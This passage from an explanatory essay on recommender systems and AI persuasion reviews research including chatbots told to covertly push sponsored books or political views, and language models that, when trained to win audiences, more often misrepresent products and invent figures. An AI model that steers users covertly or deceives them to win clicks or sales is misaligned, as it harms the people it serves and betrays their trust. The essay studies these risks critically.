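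Alves and colleagues consider their effect normal for a nudge, citing a review that found an average increase of 15.3% in healthy eating choices. The reliability of published averages like this is disputed.

The dispute is about an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and found an average effect size (d) of 0.43. Maier and colleagues replied the same year with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, which estimated a d of 0.04, with a 95% range from 0.00 to 0.14 (cited in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues). If half of people would take an action without a nudge, a d of 0.43 means about 69% would take it with one, and a d of 0.04 means about 52% would.

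Publication bias arises because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Suppose twenty teams each test a nudge that does nothing. On average, one will get a statistically significant result by chance, and if only that team publishes, the literature will contain one study, which reports that the nudge works. Statisticians can use the pattern of published results to estimate how many studies are missing, but the estimate depends on assumptions about which studies go unpublished.

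DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining every trial run by two large American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the nudges raised the share who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

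The 1.4-point average is probably the best guide to what an ordinary, well-meant nudge achieves, since nobody selected the trials for their results. For a system that learns, though, how much the effects vary matters more than their average. Suppose a shop has ten possible labels, of which nine have no effect and the tenth raises sales by five points. The average effect is half a point, but a bandit that finds the tenth label will gain nearly all of the five. If all ten labels have about the same small effect, the bandit gains little by choosing among them.

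Shani-Narkiss and colleagues worry that companies could exploit the belief that nudges are too weak to do harm. Their experiment shows that a hidden influence can be strong in a laboratory task, but not how strong it would be in a shop.

### A chatbot that promotes books

Unlike a label, which can add a few words to a recommendation, a chatbot can discuss the choice with the customer, find out what they like, and describe every option in terms chosen for them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the added effect on people's choices when the chatbot is used to sell something.

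In January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. For each participant, software picked a random fifth of the books shown and treated them as sponsored. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. If people chose them more than 20% of the time, the excess measures how much they were steered.

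The participants fell into five groups. The first used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The second talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally. The third group's chatbot had instructions to persuade them to take the sponsored books. The fourth group used the same chatbot but received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. The fifth group's chatbot had instructions to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so.

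| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade changed the outcome for about 34 in every 100 participants, compared with the neutral chatbot. The researchers used five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them.

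Salvi and colleagues compared the descriptions of sponsored and other books within each conversation to see how the chatbots influenced readers' choices. The persuading chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It almost always praised sponsored books in superlatives, which it rarely used for the others, and was much more likely to connect them with the reader's tastes. It described the other books flatly or with caveats. Outright false claims were rare.

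Making the alternatives sound less appealing seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored book. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the others or described them blandly. The chatbot selected these tactics itself in response to each conversation, so the link may not be causal. For example, a participant who was already lukewarm about one of the other books might have prompted the caveat.

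Only 22.3% of participants who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those who talked to the one that hid its intent. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. The accuracy figures in the table are low mainly because anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive. It wrote less about the sponsored books, referred less often to the reader's tastes and treated the other books more fairly. People still chose a sponsored book almost twice as often with the chatbot as with the search page.

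The labels had surprisingly little effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, although the margin of error allows for a real drop of up to about 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes this comparison weaker than one between groups randomised together. The label shows that someone has paid for a book's promotion, but not that the chatbot is underselling the other four. In some conversations the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The 35.1% accuracy probably understates how many people saw the labels, because the question was about bias, and participants may not regard a labelled ad as biased.

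Salvi and colleagues then tested whether participants wanted the books they had picked by letting them keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money more often.

That is one reasonable reading, but most participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book costing several times as much. They evidently didn't care much about any of the books, and people are easier to steer when little is at stake. Participants who kept the book also showed only that they wanted it after hearing the pitch, not that they enjoyed it more than they would have enjoyed the one they would otherwise have picked.

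Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot. The 1.2-point fall in the search group was not significant. A drop of 5 points from about 35% means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds, while the rest stood by their choice even after learning how the chatbot had influenced it.

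All five models were following a written instruction. Meta trained AdLlama on clicks, but nobody had trained these models on purchases, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot could learn from millions of sales. Such training might increase the effect, and so might promoting books that suit the reader instead of random ones. Persuasion was probably easier than in a real shop, because participants weren't spending their own money and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. The experiment also didn't compare the models with a human salesperson.

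### Advertising in chatbots

Companies have strong reasons to try this, because language models are expensive to run and many people use them without paying. Google began showing ads in its AI search summaries in 2024. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort". In its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised that it would label the ads and that they would not influence the answers.

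If a company keeps that promise, its ads resemble the placement groups in the book experiment, where the effect was small. The large effects came when the model itself promoted the product, and a user can't easily tell from a single answer whether a model is doing that. Retailers already have shopping assistants that could do it, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, but their existence isn't evidence that they favour sponsored products. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of Americans bought something with the help of AI in December 2025.

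Outsiders can also try to influence a chatbot without paying its operator, by publishing material that they hope it will draw on. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) call its political use a growing concern and think it could have larger effects than those they measured.

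### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues ran a test much closer to everyday use than a single session with a sales pitch. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. All of them were paid to have at least ten conversations a week on subjects they chose themselves.

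The experiment was about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In one group, the chatbot had instructions to argue against the participant's existing view whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
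|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is at the edge of what the experiment could detect. The 95% range for the one-point shift is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on that measure alone there may have been no effect. Seven weekly surveys during the treatment showed no sign that the effect was growing.

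Much of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the chatbot's arguments, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page. Still, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of all conversations.

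Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on the people whom the arguments actually reached by dividing the overall effect by the increase in exposure:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The 0.51 is the increase in the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation. The result is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. A typical covert conversation also contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

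The timing of the measurements probably widened the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas some participants had last heard a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among participants whose conversations gave an opening for a covert argument in the 24 hours before that survey, the overall effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That figure is only suggestive, because participants' own choice of topics determined who was in this group.

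On a five-point scale, participants rated the covert chatbot 0.13 points higher on trying to persuade them and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it, but they did not use it measurably less during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues argue that a company faces a trade-off, because stronger or more frequent arguments would persuade more people but be easier to notice. In the book experiment, too, the chatbot that hid its intent was less persuasive than the one that didn't.

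The two experiments differ for a fairly simple reason. Someone who asks a chatbot to help them choose a book has already raised the subject, expects advice, and usually has no firm opinion about the titles on offer. The chatbot in the book experiment therefore had a chance to sell in every conversation. Velez and colleagues had to wait for people to bring up money or work, and then change a view those people already held. Their result is reassuring about covert political persuasion by a chatbot that people use for other things, but it is little evidence about shopping assistants.

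It also has limits within politics. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But their chatbot was deliberately restrained and worked only from a written instruction, and they note that further training can make a model more persuasive.

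## Why a click can misstate what the user wants

A viewer decides whether to click before watching anything, so a click reflects what the poster led them to expect. Suppose the streaming service with the romance and comedy posters tries a third that makes the same film look like a thriller. It shows 1,000 viewers whichever of the two accurate posters fits their taste, and shows another 1,000 the misleading one.

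| | Honest posters, matched to taste | Misleading poster |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | 115 | 130 |
| Share of plays finished | 80% | 20% |
| Finished plays | 92 | 26 |
| Abandoned plays | 23 | 104 |

A system that maximises plays will pick the misleading poster because it gets 13% more plays than the honest ones. But 72% fewer people watch the film to the end, and more than four times as many give up on it. About 71% of the misleading poster's plays would have to be finished to match the honest posters' total of finished plays.

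The harm is also easier to detect than the gain. With 1,000 viewers in each group, the difference in plays is about one standard error and could easily be luck, whereas the difference in finished plays is more than six standard errors. A service that counted only plays would need several times as many viewers to be confident in its choice, and would still choose wrongly.

Netflix counts only good-quality plays when it compares artwork, which would probably rule out a poster like this. But people sometimes finish things they wish they had never started, so even watching to the end is imperfect evidence of what they want.

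### A host who keeps refilling the bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who wants a guest to be happy. The guest eats nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been the right choice.

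Their model assumes that the platform means as well as the host does. Any harm comes from the assumption that people want whatever they consume, and not from the pursuit of profit. The user scrolls through a stream of items, and two decision-makers share control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the latest item. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead. The outcome depends on four quantities:

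- p, the content's "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next item without thinking.
- q, its span, is the chance after each item that system 2 still has something to gain from another.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

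A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W, because they get nothing from it and lose the time. Adding the phases gives

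engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the second number would be negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform and both numbers are zero.

Take W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. Now suppose the platform makes its content more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Net utility |
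|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The columns move in opposite directions because, as p increases, engagement rises at the rate 1/(1 − p)² and utility falls at W times that rate. Engagement peaks at p = 5/6, where the user consumes ten items and gets no net benefit from the visit. Beyond that point, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. They connect this with heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

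The platform can't detect the problem from average session length. Suppose an A/B test shows that a change lengthens the average session from five items to eight. The change may have raised p from 0 to 0.75, which cuts the user's utility from 5 to 2, or it may have raised q from 0.8 to 0.875 by keeping the content interesting for longer, which raises utility from 5 to 8. One warning sign would be that fewer people visit but they stay longer.

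Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + 1.25p in the same example, utility rises from 5 to 7.25 as p goes from 0 to 0.6 and then falls, while engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.91. Engagement can also mislead when system 1 plays no part, for instance if a platform offers a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement comes close to maximising utility.

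The model therefore doesn't show that real platforms harm their users. That depends on the platforms' content, which someone has to measure. The model also assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, but some people will think an evening of unplanned fun has value.

An extension of the model deals with presentation. On many pages people choose from a set of thumbnails or titles, and these previews can hook system 1 before the user has seen any of the content. In the extended model, the user looks over the options in random order and clicks the first one that hooks system 1. System 2 gets to choose only if none of them does. With n options that each have a chance p of hooking system 1,

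chance that system 1 chooses = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten thumbnails has a 10% chance of triggering system 1, system 1 makes the choice 65% of the time. If livelier pictures raise each chance to 20%, it makes the choice 89% of the time, although the videos are the same. Adding options has a similar effect. In most of the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the number of options that maximised engagement was higher than the number that was best for the user.

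### Temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, put the conflict into the items themselves. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they judge something than when they choose it. Suppose λ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings:

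| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Celebrity clip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |

A user offered both the clip and the documentary will watch the clip, although they would rate the documentary higher. Adding the clip to a page that offered only the documentary therefore lowers the user's enrichment from 8 to 2. In a standard model of choice, by contrast, an extra option can't hurt, because the user can ignore it.

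Anwar and colleagues treat temptation as a property of the item, but a different picture or headline could change how tempting the item is without changing its enrichment. If a plainer thumbnail cut the clip's temptation from 9 to 3, the clip's choice score would drop to 2.75 and the user would watch the documentary.

The model also explains why recommending only worthy items can fail. Users can always do something else, and if that is scrolling through gossip with a choice score of 5, they choose the gossip over the documentary. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

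Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users to test how much it matters what users would do if they weren't on the platform. When the platform's content was more enriching than those alternatives, recommending by clicks served users better than recommending by ratings, because it kept them from the less enriching alternatives. When the alternatives were more enriching, click-based recommendations kept users from them. The researchers also used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but they had to simulate what people had been offered and assume that temptation didn't affect the ratings. Their results show what would follow if temptation works as they modeled it, but they don't measure how strong it is in real users.

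### What people click and what they say they want

Most research comparing engagement with people's own judgements concerns which items a system picks. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

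Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues found that people also rated its tweets higher than those in the chronological feed, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, and those tweets expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference in ratings fits the idea that engagement is a better guide to what people want for some kinds of content than for others. The participants were crowdworkers who rated tweets one at a time in a survey, so their reactions may differ from those of people scrolling through a feed.

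The results of a much larger experiment at Netflix are more favourable to engagement. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in 2025. Some kept the old recommender, while the others got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%, the number of titles people gave a thumbs-up by 0.57%, and the number they watched for at least half an hour, or to the end if shorter, by 1.3%.

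The average play got slightly worse on some measures. The shares of plays that reached half an hour or earned a thumbs-up fell a little, although the shares that reached 15 and 45 minutes did not change measurably. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, suggest that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that they liked these extra titles less on average. If so, users found more that they liked even though the average fell, and a company could reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it counted satisfying plays or calculated their share of all plays.

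Other recent work also finds that clicks and satisfaction often go together. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports that personalised ranking on a news site raised the click-through rate without raising the share of clicks that readers cancelled because the article was irrelevant. Time spent after a click rose by 1.67%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found a strong correlation between users' reported satisfaction and their behaviour on a video platform. Even when the overall correlation is strong, behaviour can badly misstate satisfaction with some items, as the political tweets show.

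Results that measure only engagement are harder to interpret. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) describes a recommender that favours videos likely to open a gap between what a viewer knows and what they want to know. In a large live test, the recommender raised the click-through rate, video views and time spent, and the platform adopted it. All three measures would rise whether viewers were glad to have their curiosity satisfied or kept clicking and were disappointed.

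Regret, like uplift, is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the recommendation. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated it with artificial travellers who chose restaurants, parks and other outings. A standard recommender, which ignored much of the burden of getting there, left 39.7% of them worse off than their own choice would have and 43.8% better off, with a gain on average. A recommender given everyone's exact tastes still left 27.8% worse off, partly because it didn't account for traffic, so misread preferences didn't cause all of the harm. Because the travellers and their city were invented, these percentages illustrate the problem but don't estimate its size.

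### When the presentation is what changes

There is less evidence about presentation. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) had freelance professionals write about scientific findings and varied their incentive to attract attention. Those with stronger incentives conveyed significantly less information but were no less accurate.

The attention-seeking texts made people more likely to look for further information, and interested readers ended up knowing more. But most readers didn't look further, and Serra-Garcia found that they knew less and held more biased beliefs than if they had read texts written without the incentive. A click count would make these texts look successful because it leaves out people who read only the teaser. The writers were people, but training a model on clicks creates a similar incentive.

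However, withholding information doesn't always win clicks. "Curiosity gap" headlines describe an article vaguely instead of summarising it. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) point out that laboratory and field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such headlines attract more readers. A learning system would use these headlines only where they won more clicks.

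Personalised pictures can mislead more subtly, because a picture that is accurate for one viewer may give another the wrong idea. *What Would You Click?* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes a different video thumbnail for each user. For a travel video, it might show landscapes to one person and local food to another. It finds the frames that best match the user's interests, and an image generator then edits the top one to add details from the others. Because image generators can invent objects, the system checks each thumbnail against the video and tries again if they don't match. In a user study, the thumbnails did better on click preference.

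Such a check can catch a dish that never appears in the video, but a thumbnail can match a frame and still misrepresent the video as a whole. If the food takes up twenty seconds of a twenty-minute video, someone who clicks for the food will be disappointed. Zhao and colleagues recognise a version of this risk, and their system also favours frames central to the video's topic. Knowing which thumbnail viewers would click still doesn't establish whether they were satisfied afterwards. In the Brazilian book experiment, readers chose unfamiliar books more often when these had labels but reported slightly lower satisfaction.

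### What clicks get right

Clicks are plentiful, take almost no effort, and contain information about the user's tastes. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news service had listed in their profiles with the articles they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was one they had listed.

Some economists have estimated how much people gain from systems that learn from behaviour. They usually measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) analysed a randomised experiment at a large online retailer, where personalised rankings led shoppers to search and buy more than a uniform bestseller list did. The retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit, but Donnelly and colleagues estimate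 that consumer surplus still rose substantially. They suggest that serving customers well may benefit a retailer because those customers return. Greminger (2022) similarly finds that rankings designed to maximise revenue can raise consumer welfare, and that they come fairly close to the ranking that would maximise it.

These gains may shrink or disappear when sellers respond. In a study of hotel bookings, Kaye estimates that personalised ranking would raise consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue if hotels kept their prices the same, but reduce it by 5% of booking revenue if hotels adjusted their prices.

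These estimates all concern which products people see and in what order, not how a shop presents each one. They are also based on the assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues question, that people's choices show what a product is worth to them. An impulse purchase that the buyer regrets a week later would count as a gain. The assumption is safer for purchases than for clicks, though, because a purchase costs the buyer money.

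Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so their viewing doesn't show what a title is worth to them in money. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026, first posted November 2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, estimate that replacing its recommender with a simple popularity ranking would reduce engagement by 12%. They expect that subscribers who stay longer are generally better off, but note that extra viewing could have different causes, with different effects on welfare. They therefore "refrain from making precise claims about the user value" of the recommendations.

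### The trouble with asking

Surveys are an imperfect alternative to inferring what people want from their behaviour, because few people answer them and those who do may not be typical. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with the weekly surveys on a research platform for news, even though its operators had tried to keep them short. Answers about satisfaction were also extremely sparse on the video platform where they correlated with behaviour.

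Ranking by what people say they want can have drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by the participant's own ratings. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Half of the twenty or so tweets had been selected for engagement, and the set may have included few civil posts from opponents, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might get a better result.

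Stated preferences are also incomplete. In the news audit, users' profiles captured their main interests but missed much of the variety in what they clicked. A reader who lists politics and science and then opens a football story may have given in to temptation or forgotten to list football.

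## Deceptive presentations that win clicks and sales

Nobody has to intend a deception for a learning system to produce one. Suppose a hotel site has a language model write two descriptions of each room, keeps whichever gets more bookings, and trains the model to write more like the winners. One description in fifty contains a false claim, such as a sea view that the room doesn't have, and a false description beats an honest one 60% of the time. After each round,

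new share of false descriptions = s² + 2s(1 − s)w

Here s is the share of false descriptions before the round, and w is the chance that a false description beats an honest one. The first term covers pairs in which both descriptions are false, and the second covers mixed pairs. One round raises the share from 2% to 2.4%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the model copies the winning descriptions faithfully and w stays the same, the share reaches 11% after ten rounds and 46% after twenty.

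This can happen only if the pool already contains false descriptions, the reward ignores guests' disappointment, and nobody checks the descriptions against the rooms and deletes the false ones. A model that writes thousands of texts will usually produce some false ones. If the site subtracted refunds and complaints from bookings, w could drop below 50%, and the same formula would then drive the false descriptions out. The misleading thriller poster won the most plays under these three conditions, but that example assumed that viewers would fall for it. Experiments are needed to test whether people respond more to deceptive or pressuring variants.

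### Headlines that beat their rivals

The website Upworthy ran thousands of such experiments between 2013 and 2015. According to Nieman Lab, it showed small shares of its visitors different headlines for the same story, 4.3 on average, and then switched to the one with the most clicks. The Upworthy Research Archive offers researchers 4,873 of these tests for exploring ideas and another 22,743 for confirming them. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) point out in *Linguistic effects on news headline success* that comparing headlines for the same article rules out many other explanations for a difference in clicks.

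Upworthy reported that two research teams found negative words in a headline brought 2.3% more clicks. That would raise a click-through rate of 5% to about 5.1%. Claire Robertson, who worked on one of the studies, told PsyPost that the idea came from her habit of scrolling through bad news during the pandemic even though she knew it made her feel bad. A negative headline can be accurate, so this result is about emotional pull, not deception.

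Readers do not reliably click more often on headlines that software classifies as clickbait. When researchers gave the same news story different headlines, each with a single clickbait feature, these aroused no more curiosity than ordinary headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias have proposed a theory based on the psychology of curiosity to explain why vague headlines win only some tests.

A system that tests its headlines will drop clickbait that fails, so testing can make some headlines plainer.

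### Pressure built into a choice

Dark patterns have had much larger effects than headlines. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested them on large samples of American adults. After about ten minutes of questions, mostly about privacy, participants read that the researchers had identified them and signed them up for a data protection plan, which would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. They could then accept or decline the plan.

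In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" had to either accept after all or select "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". In the aggressive version, people who still refused faced up to three more screens with ten-second countdowns, followed by a last prompt on which "No, cancel" counted as accepting. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator:

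| | No dark pattern | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | not given | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

A system rewarded for sign-ups would choose the aggressive version, which signed up 12 more people per hundred than the mild one, even after allowing for those who quit. A company that also watched for anger would probably prefer the mild version, which more than doubled acceptance without a visible backlash. Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns the most insidious for this reason.

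A second experiment, with 3,777 people, showed that some people who sign up don't know they have agreed to anything. Half of the participants saw a question asking whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them answered yes, which signed them up, but only half of those people later said that they had accepted. The price hardly affected acceptance, which was 19.8% at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that could be chance.

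But nobody paid, and 73.7% of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, therefore built a mock trading platform that sold a financial product and required immediate payment. Dark patterns still changed people's decisions, but fewer people completed the purchase once they had to enter payment details. Zac and colleagues conclude that customers are most vulnerable to dark patterns on sites that already hold their payment details and let them buy with one click.

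### Competing for a simulated audience

People designed the dark patterns in the experiments above. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models trained only to win over an audience would start to mislead it. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches based on Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

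GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters. One was a girl from Kansas with a dog called Toto, and another was a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that the model wrote before it, and trains the model to imitate them:

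loss = −ln π(winning message | item)

This is close to a single round of the hotel example. Text feedback adds a second task, which is to predict the thoughts of all 20 characters:

loss = −ln π(winning message | item) − sum of ln π(each character's thoughts | item, both messages)

The idea is that a comment can identify which part of a pitch worked, whereas a win shows only that the whole pitch did better. El and Zou then put each trained model up against its untrained version, so that 50% would be a tie:

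| Share of choices won | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, people labelled 20 examples and agreed with GPT-4o on 16 to 18 of them.

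| Share of messages | Qwen: untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama: untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
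| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, but the article had reported at least 78. Bad behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. The exception was Llama, which invented fewer figures in social media posts after training and still won more often.

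El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Llama gained 6.3 percentage points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and 5.9 points with text feedback, which raised it by 14.0%. The 14.0% rise was from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's posts with invented figures, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be chance.

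Misrepresentation can't explain much of the gain in sales either. Even if each additional misleading pitch had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, Llama's win rate would have risen by only about 0.16 points, but it rose by 5.9. Most of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o classified as acceptable. If those classifications were correct, a company could filter out the misleading pitches and lose almost no sales.

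El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Most of the models' average gains were at least as large as before. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. But invented figures in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%, so some of the original increases depended on who was in the audience.

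### What simulated audiences leave out

El and Zou also asked 38 people to compare sales pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the model had become more persuasive to people, though the comparisons covered only 49 products and nobody bought anything. It's hardly evidence that deception persuades people, because at the rate GPT-4o found, only one or two of those 49 pitches would have been misleading.

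The simulated customers never receive the watch case, so they can't discover that it isn't silicone. Real buyers can check a claim, return a product or warn others, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the problem. They also note that simulated customers may favour text simply because it resembles their own writing. They didn't train a model on randomly chosen pitches, which would have helped to separate the effect of competition from that of further training. Simulated customers will become more realistic, though, if people start using AI assistants to shop for them.

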